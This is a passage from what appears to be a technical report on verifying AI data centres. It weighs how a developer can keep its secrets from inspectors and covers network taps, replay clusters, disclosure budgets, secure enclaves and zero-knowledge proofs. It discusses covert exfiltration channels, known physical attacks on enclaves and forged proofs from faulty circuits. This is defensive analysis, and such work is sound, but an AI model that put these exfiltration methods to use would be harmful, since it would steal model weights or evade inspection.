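| Magnetic fields | 100 bits per second through 1 mm of aluminium; 40 at 1.5 metres through a metal cage | None, because the channel is so slow | No |

Cankaya's work on taps gave a radio rate of 1,000 bits per second at three metres. The survey reports a worse figure for the prover, 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall, again using only a computer's ordinary memory. At that speed, the 10-kilobyte description would get out in less than a second.

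### Which defences the prover can reuse

Physical barriers work regardless of who built the transmitter. A metal box weakens a radio signal from the verifier's tap as much as one from the prover's server, and air gaps and power filters also work equally well on both parties' equipment. The prover would still want to supply these barriers itself, or at least examine them, because a box from the verifier could have a transmitter built into its wall.

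The jamming described in the survey doesn't protect the prover from the verifier. The verifier generates noise that the prover can't predict. In one version, it gives its own sensor the exact pattern of the noise, so that the sensor can subtract the noise and detect the remaining signals. A receiver that the verifier had hidden nearby could do the same. The jammer is also a powerful transmitter under the verifier's control. To contain the verifier's equipment, the prover would have to run its own jammer and keep the pattern secret.

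The listening equipment could make the prover less secure. To catch hidden transmissions, the verifier would point an antenna at the prover's racks from inside the enclosure. The survey describes how researchers reconstructed the image on a computer screen from its stray radio signals, and stole encryption keys by listening to the sounds a computer made while calculating. A verifier with an antenna next to AI chips would be well placed to attempt similar attacks.

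The prover can't check such a sensor the way it checks a tap, by recomputing a hash, because it can't predict random radio noise. It therefore couldn't tell honest readings from readings with a hidden message. Limiting the sensor to an occasional alarm would help. The survey also suggests keeping the sensors' exact sensitivity secret to make a cheating prover more nervous. But an honest prover would have reason to be nervous too, since it wouldn't know how much the sensors could pick up.

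A stricter leakage target, under which a 10-kilobyte description would take a year to leak, would require a signal about 118 decibels below the noise in the one-gigahertz example. The figure for the survey's kilobit is 62 decibels, so the signal would have to be about 400,000 times weaker. According to the survey, tests of some existing enclosures found that they weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, but enclosures for AI racks need openings for air, power and many optical fibres. An enclosure for a few taps needs much less of all three. If the prover also used its own jamming, it might be able to meet the stricter target for a small room of verifier's equipment, though doing so for the whole site would be unrealistic.

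The channels that the survey ignores could also matter here. A magnetic signal of 40 bits per second is too slow to run a secret AI service, but it could carry the 10 kilobytes in about 33 minutes. Such signals fade within a few metres, so the prover can guard against them by keeping the verifier's equipment well away from outside walls and searching anyone who comes close to it.

### What engineers have built

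When Cankaya and colleagues published the gateway, they had only simulated it in software. The closest thing to a hardware test since then is *Network Traffic Hashing*, in which the hardware company Amodo Design tried to hash live traffic on a 400-gigabit link. One server generated packets, and a second, with a 32-core processor, hashed them. The second server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with packets of 512 bytes or less. A programmable network card from Nvidia was too slow, reaching only about 162 gigabits per second with its built-in encryption hardware.

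This is encouraging for the hashing stage, though small packets may be a problem. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a model streaming its answer one token at a time produces packets of about 200 bytes, which is in the range where Amodo's server fell behind. But a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries only a quarter as much traffic as the one Amodo tested.

The choice of hash function is a bigger problem for the prover. The two functions that performed best, SipHash and AES-GMAC, are *keyed*, so their output depends on a secret key as well as the data. Amodo Design sees a possible advantage in this, because only the verifier's hardware could produce a valid record. But a prover without the key can't recompute the hashes, so it loses its main protection. At 1,500 bytes per packet, a full 400-gigabit link carries about 32 million packets a second. If a malicious device could replace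 the 128-bit hash of every packet with arbitrary data, it could send out about 4 gigabits per second, enough to leak a terabyte of model weights in roughly half an hour.

Neither function is designed to stop someone who has the key from finding two records with the same hash, so a prover given the key could later present a false record that matched. Revealing the key after the event wouldn't help, because the verifier may ask for the record months later.

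An ordinary hash function without a key suits both sides. Amodo tested one, BLAKE3, which was the slowest and kept up only when packets reached 9,000 bytes. But BLAKE3 works much better on large inputs, so hashing several packets together, as the gateway already does, would probably close much of the gap. Purpose-built circuits are another option. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit on one mid-range FPGA could handle about 410 gigabits per second.

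Amodo has left FPGAs for later. Participants in the verification workshop discussed the same choice, and *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that programmable network cards are easier to experiment with but less secure than FPGAs. The prover would like a simple tap, and a server is even further from that because it has an operating system and many more parts in which someone could hide a transmitter. Amodo expects this approach to need roughly one server per link.

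The test covered only hashing, not the splitters, the jointly made random numbers or the Timing Warden, which are the parts that let the prover check and limit what the verifier receives. *Fides*, an open-source project, has tried out some related ideas in software using simulated data, including a detector for regular hidden signals. Its documentation summarises Amodo's own review of the engineering needed for network taps and replay under the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Amodo considered only four of the 17 areas of work active, and rated the wardens against side channels "not on track".

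In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman uses this lack of progress to argue against Plan A. He says the system would still depend on the parties trusting each other not to use inspections for spying. The gateway is a good answer to this objection for the fibre, provided the prover can recompute the hashes. His case is stronger for radio and other side channels, where the prover would rely on defences that nobody has yet tested against a verifier's device.

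## Examining secret training records on jointly guarded machines

The hashes from the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose can't show whether the prover trained on forbidden data, so somebody has to examine the original records in readable form. The prover is most exposed during this examination.

A machine needs more than the records to repeat a computation exactly. Cankaya's system draft lists the type of chip, the exact model weights, how the developer divided the work among its chips, the software versions and any custom code, and the number of requests the chips handled at once. Replaying even one answer therefore exposes some of the developer's engineering as well as its model.

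### Whose machines run the replay

The verifier would prefer machines that it trusts, because it would then know exactly which program ran and could read the code to judge whether the prover was training a model or answering customers. These machines can be much smaller than the data centre. If they have 1% of its computing power, and replaying a computation takes ten times as much computing power as running it originally, they can check one computation in a thousand. A cheating prover could then expect to get about a thousand false computations past the verifier before being caught.

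But the prover would be putting its secrets into the verifier's computer. In August 2026, a reviewer of the verification methods in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, called the trust problems of this arrangement "quite bad". The reviewer, who doesn't claim to be an expert, thought the arrangement would probably leak algorithmic secrets and sensitive customer information. A contributor to Plan A agreed that this was a potential problem and wanted to add an open question to the reviewer's list about how tightly anyone can limit hidden egress from a replay server that the verifier trusts.

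The contributor also noted that under Plan A's default level of openness, companies would publish most of this information anyway, so the problem is worse in less open versions of the plan. That is a reasonable defence of Plan A, but it doesn't help a prover whose agreement allows it to keep its methods secret, and publishing research doesn't protect customers' messages.

If the replay runs on machines the prover trusts, the prover keeps control of its secrets. The verifier compares hashes of what enters and leaves the replay machine with the hashes from its taps. But it can't read the code, so it can confirm that the record is true and still not know whether the prover broke the rule. It also still needs some equipment of its own around the prover's machine so that it can trust the hashes.

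Shavit's proposed neutral cluster is a compromise. Both sides trust the machines, and the verifier learns only whether the prover passed or failed. A third party could run the cluster, or the prover and verifier could oversee it together. The prover would want to confirm that the cluster has no permanent storage, so that nothing remains after the check. Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type of AI chip, to avoid compatibility problems.

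Some information may leak before the cluster starts. To decide which stretches of training to examine, the verifier might need to know how far the weights moved between checkpoints. A list of those distances could give a competitor hints about how quickly the model learned and when the developer changed its settings.

| Who trusts the replay machines | What the verifier has to rely on | What the prover has to rely on | What could leak |
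|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier | Its own machines | Containment of the verifier's machines | Anything in the sampled records, including the model |
| The prover | Hashes of the inputs and outputs, and rules it can check without reading the code | Its own machines | The verdicts, and the size and timing of each computation |
| Both sides | The neutral cluster giving correct results | The neutral cluster keeping the data inside | Anything in the sampled records, if someone has tampered with the cluster |

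The neutral cluster looks fair, but it needs advanced chips that both sides trust, and rival states may never agree on any. Shavit suggests reducing the cluster's work by having the verifier ask the prover for extra details that only someone with the genuine training record could supply, such as further checkpoints between two existing ones. The prover would calculate these in its own data centre and the neutral cluster would only check them, so the cluster might not need to be equipped for large-scale training. Finding requests that a cheating prover can't satisfy is still a research problem.

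### Three clusters that check one another

Cankaya's auditing environment avoids the need for a cluster that everyone trusts. It puts at least three small clusters inside the prover's site, each with no connection to outside networks. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. An examination goes like this:

1. The verifier sends in the hashes of the records it wants to examine, over a one-way link.
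2. The prover supplies the records, a description of what they contain and the details needed for replay. Every cluster receives the same inputs.
3. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes and repeats the computation.
4. Each cluster runs a compliance program, which might check whether the model is on an approved list.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves through an output stage that the prover controls, and both sides receive it.

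If the records are in order, the result may be no more than a list of the hashes examined. Otherwise, it can also identify the hashes of the suspicious data. A missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failure by the prover. The parties investigate if the replay gives a different result or if the clusters disagree with one another, and in the latter case nothing leaves the clusters.

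Each cluster pairs a small controller with a powerful machine that does the heavy computing. The controller handles the security-critical jobs, such as comparing results and checking that both sides have signed a program. It can be simple enough for its owner to verify thoroughly, while the powerful machine can use ordinary AI chips that its owner doesn't trust.

Suppose a record contains a prompt and the paragraph a model reportedly gave in response. The controller sends the model and the prompt to the powerful machine, but not the paragraph. Without it, even a machine that someone has tampered with can't just return the expected answer, so it has to do the calculation. The controller then compares the result with the record.

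The controller has to make sure the machine can't find the answer to a job in data stored from other jobs. In an ongoing chat, for example, the customer's second request usually contains the model's answer to the first, so a machine that has already replayed the second request could look up the first answer instead of calculating it. The same problem arises in training, where the checkpoint at the end of one stretch is the starting point of the next. To prevent this, the controller could wipe the machine's memory between jobs or send related jobs to different machines.

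Holding back the answer protects the verifier against forged records but doesn't protect the prover's secrets, which depend on the comparison of verdicts. If the verifier's cluster puts stolen data in its result, the result won't match the one from the prover's cluster, and the environment won't release it. This works best if the permitted results are very short, because a long report leaves more room to hide a message in acceptable wording.

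The clusters also have to be different enough that one flaw doesn't affect all of them. Cankaya wants them to use hardware from separate suppliers and share as little code as possible. Different chips round numbers differently, but the clusters still have to produce identical results, so they could use his software to imitate the original chip. Imitation is slower, but the clusters only replay a small sample and no customer is waiting for the answer.

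Engineers have tried parts of this approach. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research system in which a small "sentry" checks the work of an untrusted processor before any output leaves. The sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, which suggests that a controller could be small enough to verify mathematically. SAFER PATH was meant to spread a computation across different processors in case some contained malicious circuits, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. Aircraft and railways have long used computers that check each other's results, mainly to guard against accidental faults. None of these systems had to run a frontier AI model while protecting it from theft by one of the system's owners.

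### Where the auditing environment could still leak

The verifier's cluster still reads all the secret training records. Comparing verdicts controls the official result, but it doesn't prevent the cluster from leaking the records by radio or through the power cable. Cankaya expects that such a small environment can be strictly guarded, and the prover depends on that being true.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives some support for this. It describes purpose-built sites that use strict partitions and one-way links to protect AI models from the most capable states, and argues that they can be built today with proven technology. But their strategy is to keep outsiders away from the models, whereas an auditing environment has to let the adversary's own computer read the model and then contain that computer.

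If every data centre has its own environment, the secrets never have to leave the site, even in encrypted form. But every extra environment is another place where something could go wrong. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, and the chances were independent, a prover with 100 of them would have about a 10% chance of at least one leak. A shared environment would reduce the number of places to guard, but the prover would have to send its secrets there, and a single breach could expose records from every site.

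Cankaya leaves several practical questions open, including how to install each side's machines and supply them with power securely. Somebody also has to provide the device that feeds data into the clusters. It sits before the point where the signal splits, so all the clusters depend on it to send the right data.

### Checking sizes instead of contents

A verifier that only wants to know whether a data centre is training a frontier model may not need to see the records. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, by Reuter and colleagues (2026), proposes a check based on how much data and computing each piece of work needs. The replay could run on machines the prover trusts, without the verifier ever seeing the code.

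The prover first commits to its model weights and the code that runs the model, so that neither can change unnoticed. It then divides the site's traffic into pairs, each with an input xᵢ and the output yᵢ that came from it. The workload is *compartmentalized* if every pair stays within three limits:

size(xᵢ) ≤ A, size(yᵢ) ≤ B, computing used to get from xᵢ to yᵢ ≤ C

Answering a customer fits these limits easily, since the output depends on the fixed model and the customer's small input. Training doesn't fit, because each step builds on the results of all the earlier ones.

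For example, an input of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens, which is small for a frontier model, would need about 2 terabytes of input, a million times as much, and its computing would exceed the limit by a similar factor. The prover could try to disguise the run as many small jobs that each do one training step. But each job's input would also have to include the current state of the training. For a very large model, that means the weights and the training algorithm's running records, which together take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or five to ten million times the size of the million-token input.

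A prover could compress the training state or look for a training method that needs less of it. Reuter and colleagues argue that a prover couldn't train a frontier model while passing their tests, even with algorithms designed to cheat. The large gap in the example makes this plausible, since a method that shrank the state a thousandfold would still leave the prover thousands of times over the limit. But the argument depends on how much state future training methods will need, which is hard to predict.

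The Plan A contributor thought the work looked promising but worried about how the verifier would know that the committed weights had been approved. A prover might otherwise split training into small pieces across many machines and load the improved weights later. The contributor suggested that wiping the machines' memory and limiting the data going in and out might prevent this.

The verifier would still learn something from the sizes, such as how long customers' requests are. The prover could hide most of this by padding inputs and outputs to a few standard lengths. This leak is very small compared with letting the verifier's computer read the model.

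*Interconnect limits* also avoid examining contents. The verifier restricts how fast groups of chips can communicate, because training usually requires them to exchange far more data than answering customers does. At 10 megabytes per second, for example, sending a one-terabyte model update would take about 28 hours. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits affected training and ordinary use differently. The verifier looks only at data about the communication, such as its volume. Training methods that require less frequent communication could make the limits less effective.

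The verifier can't use either approach to check whether the training data included forbidden biological sequences, or whether a customer used an approved model to plan an attack. Checking for violations like these still requires a program to read the records.

### A budget for what the answers reveal

Even if nothing leaks through a hidden channel, the verifier learns something from each answer. The prover can limit how much by agreeing to a *disclosure budget*, the total information that the verifier's results may carry.

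Each pass-or-fail answer can carry at most one bit, so a thousand answers a day can leak at most about 46 kilobytes a year. At that rate, a 10-kilobyte description of a training method could leak in 80 days.

Answers carry much less if the verifier can nearly always predict them. If a fraction p of the answers is "pass", the average information in each is at most

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

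| Share of answers that are "pass" | Bits per answer | Total in a year at 1,000 answers a day | Time to reveal 10 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 46 kilobytes | 80 days |
| 90% | 0.47 | 21 kilobytes | 171 days |
| 99% | 0.081 | 3.7 kilobytes | 2.7 years |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.5 kilobytes | 19 years |

If the two sides agree on the test and the prover usually complies, the bottom row is the realistic case. The prover's own cluster also calculates each verdict, so the verifier's cluster can't replace a "pass" with a "fail" to send a hidden message.

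A verifier that picks secret tests can get much closer to the top row. It could write a program that returns "pass" when the next bit of a stolen file is 1 and "fail" when it is 0. About half the answers would be failures, which would look strange if the test were meant to check whether the prover obeys a rule, but not if the verifier said it was collecting facts, such as whether more than 5% of the training data is computer code. The prover therefore has another reason to insist on seeing the program, and it should also ask how often an honest developer would fail the test.

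Some secrets are too short for any of these limits to protect. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one value from 1,024, which may be enough to find a useful training setting.

Answers with more possible values use up the budget faster. Cankaya cites a system called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply can carry two bits, so a thousand replies a day could carry about 91 kilobytes a year. The prover may also find it hard to predict when an honest auditor would be unsure.

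### Spending less of the budget

The verifier may not need a separate answer for every record. Suppose honest errors make 0.1% of checks fail, and the environment reports only whether more than five of the day's 1,000 checks failed. An honest prover would exceed that threshold about once every four and a half years. A prover that falsified 1% of its records would exceed it on about 96% of days, and a prover that falsified 0.1% would exceed it about once every two months.

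This report carries at most one bit a day, or 46 bytes a year. At that rate, revealing the 10-kilobyte description would take about 219 years. The verifier catches small violations somewhat more slowly, but the most the answers could reveal falls a thousandfold.

Faults need a separate limit because a deliberate fault may reveal more than the one bit that Cankaya counts, if the verifier can see which check failed to produce an answer. With 1,000 checks a day and at most one fault allowed, there are 1,001 possible outcomes, which could carry about 10 bits. A daily summary would hide which check had the fault. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from faults and repeated attempts, if any, the parties should accept.

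An alarm also leads to an investigation, and investigators may ask for more than a verdict. Pointing to one suspicious record out of 1,000 already takes about 10 bits, and explaining why it failed could take far more. The parties would have to agree in advance how much each stage of an investigation may reveal. Otherwise a verifier could use false alarms to get around the daily limit.

The budget also has to cover each record for as long as the record is kept. Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, because a cheating prover can't prepare for tests that don't exist yet. This makes the forward trust problem easier, but it gives the verifier more chances to ask about the same secrets. A new budget for every test would do little to limit what the verifier could learn in total, so the prover should count all the answers about a record towards the same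 budget.

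## Protected chips and cryptographic proofs

Cankaya's auditing environment lets the verifier's own cluster read the prover's records and is designed to stop that cluster from leaking them. Two other methods would keep the records off the verifier's machines. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that shields data from the machine's operator and reports which code is running, so both sides can put secrets into the same machine. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover does all the computing and sends the verifier only a short proof that the result is right.

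### How a protected chip shows what it is running

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A signed report of what the chip is running is called an *attestation*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties who distrust each other can use one:

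1. Both sides read the program and build it from source, so they know which hash the chip should report.
2. One side starts the machine. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the program itself.
3. Each side sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the protected area. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
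4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with its own. If anything differs, it sends no data.
5. If everything matches, each side sends its secrets over a connection secured with the new key.
6. The program runs, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

In an inspection, the developer could submit its training data, and the verifier could submit a secret list of forbidden sequences. The only output would be a pass or fail.

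Reading the program is a problem if the code is also secret. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list includes adding two blocks of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. This stops hidden code from sending data over the network, but a series of individually harmless additions could still encode a stolen secret in the permitted result, so the prover would still need a disclosure budget.

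### Two demonstrations

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early test that the nonprofit ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The aim was to evaluate a model without the evaluator seeing the model or the model's owner seeing the questions. According to Trask and colleagues, the test ran GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset hosted by AISI. It showed that the procedure worked, but GPT-2 has been public since 2019, so there was no valuable model to protect.

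The newer demonstration used real secrets. Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on a protected Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supplied prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The set-up was designed to keep Google from seeing the prompts and to keep AVERI from seeing the model's weights or the code that runs it. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts.

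Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. AVERI knew and accepted that it couldn't inspect some of Google's code because it was proprietary. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, and the set-up relied on Google's services to sign and check the attestation. These gaps mainly put AVERI's prompts at risk. Google's model was fairly safe anyway because it never left Google's cloud, so the demonstration is better evidence that an inspector can trust a developer than that a developer can trust an inspector.

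A protected chip adds less than 5% computing overhead, according to an Nvidia figure that Trask and colleagues cite. They say legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. But the largest models don't fit on one chip, and the team hasn't yet tried the method on a cluster.

Harack is more optimistic. In *AI Verification* (2026), he argues that the approach in the 2024 test could already be used at scale. He thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets from a country like the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

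### Who could break the protection

An attestation is worthless if someone has misused the manufacturer's keys. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that anyone who can certify a key could sign a report for any program, even without having the chip. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider and the manufacturer won't work together against the user, which is reasonable for most commercial evaluations. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese developer under US inspection would have to trust them not to help the US government.

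Physical attacks are a more immediate problem. In 2025 researchers published three attacks in which someone places a small device between a processor and its memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the device reads encrypted memory and builds a dictionary for translating it. The most recent of the three attacks works against the newest Intel and AMD protections. SecurityWeek reports that it also breaks the attestations of Nvidia's protected GPUs, which rely on those protections. Intel and AMD responded that they don't design their products to resist physical access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that these products are supposed to protect against physical access.

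A prover can protect its secrets by keeping the machine in its own building, where the verifier can't get at the hardware to steal them. But the prover could then attack the machine and forge reports about programs that never ran, so the verifier has good reason to doubt the attestation. If the machine is in the verifier's building, the verifier could read the prover's secrets.

Even a protected area that nobody has broken into can leak. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes leaks that the researchers found in their own system at Google. The system calculates statistics from many people's data, which only programs built from published code can decrypt. In one example, it counts which apps people use on which phones. A dishonest insider adds fake users from five known groups. When a real user's record arrives,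 one of the machines sends an encrypted message that is 190 bytes long if the user belongs to one of those groups and 217 bytes long if the user belongs to a new one. The insider can therefore tell from the message's length whether the user is in one of the five groups, without decrypting anything.

The amount of memory in use can reveal the same thing, because the table of groups grows in predictable jumps. Bell-Clark and colleagues have fixed the first leak by adding random padding to the messages, and they propose fixing the second by making the jumps unpredictable. They list four more leaks as open research problems, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads memory.

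The published code ran exactly as written, so reading it for hidden transmissions wouldn't have revealed the leaks. In an AI inspection, such leaks would again favour whoever operates the machine. A prover operating it might learn about the verifier's secret tests, and a third party operating it might learn about the prover's data.

The attestation may also omit settings that affect what the program does. Gloria Z describes an audit of a WhatsApp system in which the security company Trail of Bits warned about settings that the chip doesn't measure. Such a setting could, for example, turn on a debugging log that copies the prover's records to disk, even though the program's hash is correct. The prover should insist that the measurement covers every setting that could change the program's behavior, and should still control what leaves the machine.

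### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof needs neither a protected chip nor a machine from the verifier. As Cankaya's system draft explains, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

Here C is a public computation with public input x and public output y. For a language model, w would include the weights and all the numbers the model computes along the way. If the customer's conversation is also secret, it becomes part of w, and the public values are the hashes recorded by the taps. The proof then shows the verifier that the committed model turned the hashed prompt into the hashed answer, and reveals nothing else about w.

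Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a method called *sumcheck* for proving such sums. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, the prover answers it, and the problem halves in size. A sum with a trillion terms takes about 40 rounds, and the verifier will almost certainly catch a prover that lies about the total.

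The prover usually has to reveal the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, because the architecture determines the structure of C. That could give away a valuable algorithmic secret. Cankaya cites a method that reveals only the model's approximate size, but it was designed for convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

Making a proof takes far more computing than running the model, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value and works with large whole numbers, whereas AI chips are designed for fast, low-precision arithmetic. Proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the prover has to work through the model one layer at a time.

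### What a small sample can prove

The prover doesn't have to prove every answer. Cankaya starts from a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one GPU to make a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. One GPU can therefore make about 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs can make about 11,000. If the verifier chooses n requests at random and every proof succeeds, it can be 95% confident that the share of non-compliant requests is no more than

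p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 11,000 proofs, the limit is about 0.03%. The 100 GPUs are only 0.05% of the 200,000 in Cankaya's example. But these GPUs handle about 17 billion requests a day, so a limit of 0.03% still allows roughly 5 million forbidden ones.

Larger models need more computing per proof. Cankaya assumes, based on zkLLM's results, that a model 100 times larger needs ten times as much. That may be optimistic, because *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* says that the computing needed to prove a multiplication with sumcheck rises in proportion to the size of the tables. The last column below uses this more cautious assumption.

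| GPUs making proofs | Limit for 13 billion parameters | 100 times larger, tenfold cost | 100 times larger, hundredfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28% | 2.7% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.028% | 0.28% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.0028% | 0.028% | 0.28% |

Even in the last column, 1,000 GPUs would be only 0.5% of the site's GPUs, so the idea still looks practical if the proofs work at that scale.

The reviewer of Plan A's verification methods reached a similar conclusion from experiments with tiny models, in which proving one token took over a million times longer than producing it. A prover that set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could still prove one token in every billion. In the earlier example, where 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is about 35,000 proofs a day.

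A contributor to Plan A consulted specialists and replied that a proof of one token also has to cover every token before it. With 10,000 tokens of context, each proof would take ten thousand times as much computation, and the site could make only three or four a day. The verifier would then learn very little from a day without a failure, and even after a year without one, the limit would be about 0.24%.

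Cankaya's example avoids most of this overhead because each proof covers a whole request in one pass. Newer systems also prove a complete answer at once instead of starting again for each token. But AI companies use one program to read a prompt and another to write the answer, and these programs round numbers slightly differently. A proof that treats the finished answer as one long text may therefore not match the original computation exactly.

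The reviewer found that proofs were about ten times faster with a whole-number version of the model, but this version sometimes chose a different token from the original. A cheating prover could use these mismatches to hide about 0.3 bits in each token, three times as much as in the earlier calculation for replay.

Proof systems can also contain mistakes. The Plan A contributor pointed to a history of faulty circuits (the equations a proof must satisfy) that accepted false statements without warning. Suppose a circuit is meant to show that 17 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. It checks that 17 = 5 × q + r, but the designer forgets to require r to be less than 5. A prover could then claim a remainder of 12, with q = 1, and the proof would pass. Such a mistake lets a prover deceive the verifier but doesn't expose the prover's secrets. Mistakes that leak secret values into the proof are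 a greater concern for the prover, so both sides have reason to examine the circuit.

### What proofs cost today

Most existing proof systems cover *inference*, which means running a finished model. Proofs about training also have to show how each step changed the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* collects recent performance figures for both, but they aren't directly comparable because the systems used different hardware and settings.

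| What the proof covers | System | Model size | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference on 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one GPU |
| A complete generated text | DeepProve | 270 million | 1 minute for 86 tokens, without a GPU |
| Inference | Attestable | 31 billion | 1 second for 53 tokens on one GPU |
| One fine-tuning step | VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU |
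| One fine-tuning step | VFT | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds on two to four GPUs |
| Performance of a trained model on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds on one GPU, for the operations it covers |

Attestable's figure is by far the most impressive, but it comes from a company blog post that has not been peer-reviewed. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove more than 200,000 requests of 2,048 tokens a day, about 20 times as many as in Cankaya's example. The 803 seconds for zkLLM may be too pessimistic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports a proving time of 48 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model with the same number of tokens, although the two measurements may not include the same work.

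Both fine-tuning systems prove training done with a low-compute method that leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small addition to it, so the prover can commit to the main weights once and reuse the commitment. VeriLoRA's proofs still take about a thousand times longer than the training steps. At 249 seconds per proof, proving 10,000 steps would take one GPU 29 days. A frontier model's original training changes all of its weights, which is much harder to prove.

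### Proving a frontier training run

Baker and colleagues report an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the extra cost during training could be 2% to 10%. Their method would avoid most of the work by checking random parts of the run instead of proving every calculation.

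The developer first commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, its chips hash selected intermediate results, while the verifier's taps hash the traffic between machines. The verifier later picks a step and a random sample of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves that the sampled numbers follow from the committed data and procedure. With a sample of 4,605 numbers, the verifier would almost certainly notice if 1% of the step's numbers were wrong, but would have only about a 37% chance of noticing if 0.01% were wrong.

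This design is attractive for the prover because its procedure stays secret. A public program checks the private description, so the verifier learns only the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The developer could also prove that it kept to a limit on total computing. Each proof carries a running total

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t) ≤ F_max

where f(t) is the computing used in step t and F_max is the agreed limit. To check the ban on biological sequences, the developer could prove that a public filter had flagged very little of a random sample of its data. The filter would have to be public, though, which would make it easier for a cheat to prepare data that passes.

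None of this has run at frontier scale. The estimate of 2% to 10% applies to a training run that costs about $100 million, and most of that overhead comes from making calculations exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base the repeatability part on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The overhead would be much higher for one common way of dividing a model among chips, because the existing settings for repeatable calculations reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

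They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving *backpropagation*, the calculation that works out how to change each weight. They say nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof of the chip's actual arithmetic, since VeriLoRA has already proved a whole-number version for fine-tuning. If this problem can't be solved, they would have to redesign the protocol.

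The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that both are increasingly important in frontier AI development. A developer that relies on either would still have to let some machine read its training records.

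## Keeping the inspector from disrupting training or inventing a violation

A cryptographic proof can keep the prover's records from the verifier, but a verifier can do damage without learning any secrets. It could stop or slow a training run, which the prover would notice quickly. It could corrupt the data or the weights, which the prover might not notice until the model is finished. It could plant a backdoor in the prover's machines for later disruption. Or it could fabricate evidence that the prover broke the rules, without tampering with the machines at all.

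### What each kind of equipment can do

With a passive splitter, the verifier can only read traffic, as long as an optical isolator stops the verifier's tap from sending light back into the line. Cankaya notes that purely passive taps also remove the worry that a verifier might insert a backdoor into a model during training.

Even a splitter weakens the link's signal, by about 0.5 decibels if it diverts 10% of the light. Cankaya expects this loss to cause measurably more link failures across a large site, because data from Meta's data centres show that some links already receive very little light. He prefers splitters that divert 5% where possible, although the tap then receives a fainter signal.

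Splitters don't work on copper cables, which often connect the chips within a rack. To watch that traffic, the verifier would need either a modified network switch or an *inline device* that reads the signal and sends it on. Traffic has to pass through an inline device, so the device can delay, change or drop the data.

Software on the prover's servers could do the most damage, depending on its permissions. A connection that lets a tap upload data to the cluster is also risky, because a malicious tap could use it to interfere with the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that a tap might use such a connection to fill a cluster's memory with random data and then retrieve it, to show that the memory holds little else.

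This table shows what a fully malicious version of each kind of equipment could do.

| Equipment | Stop or slow a run | Corrupt data or weights | Plant access | Fabricate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
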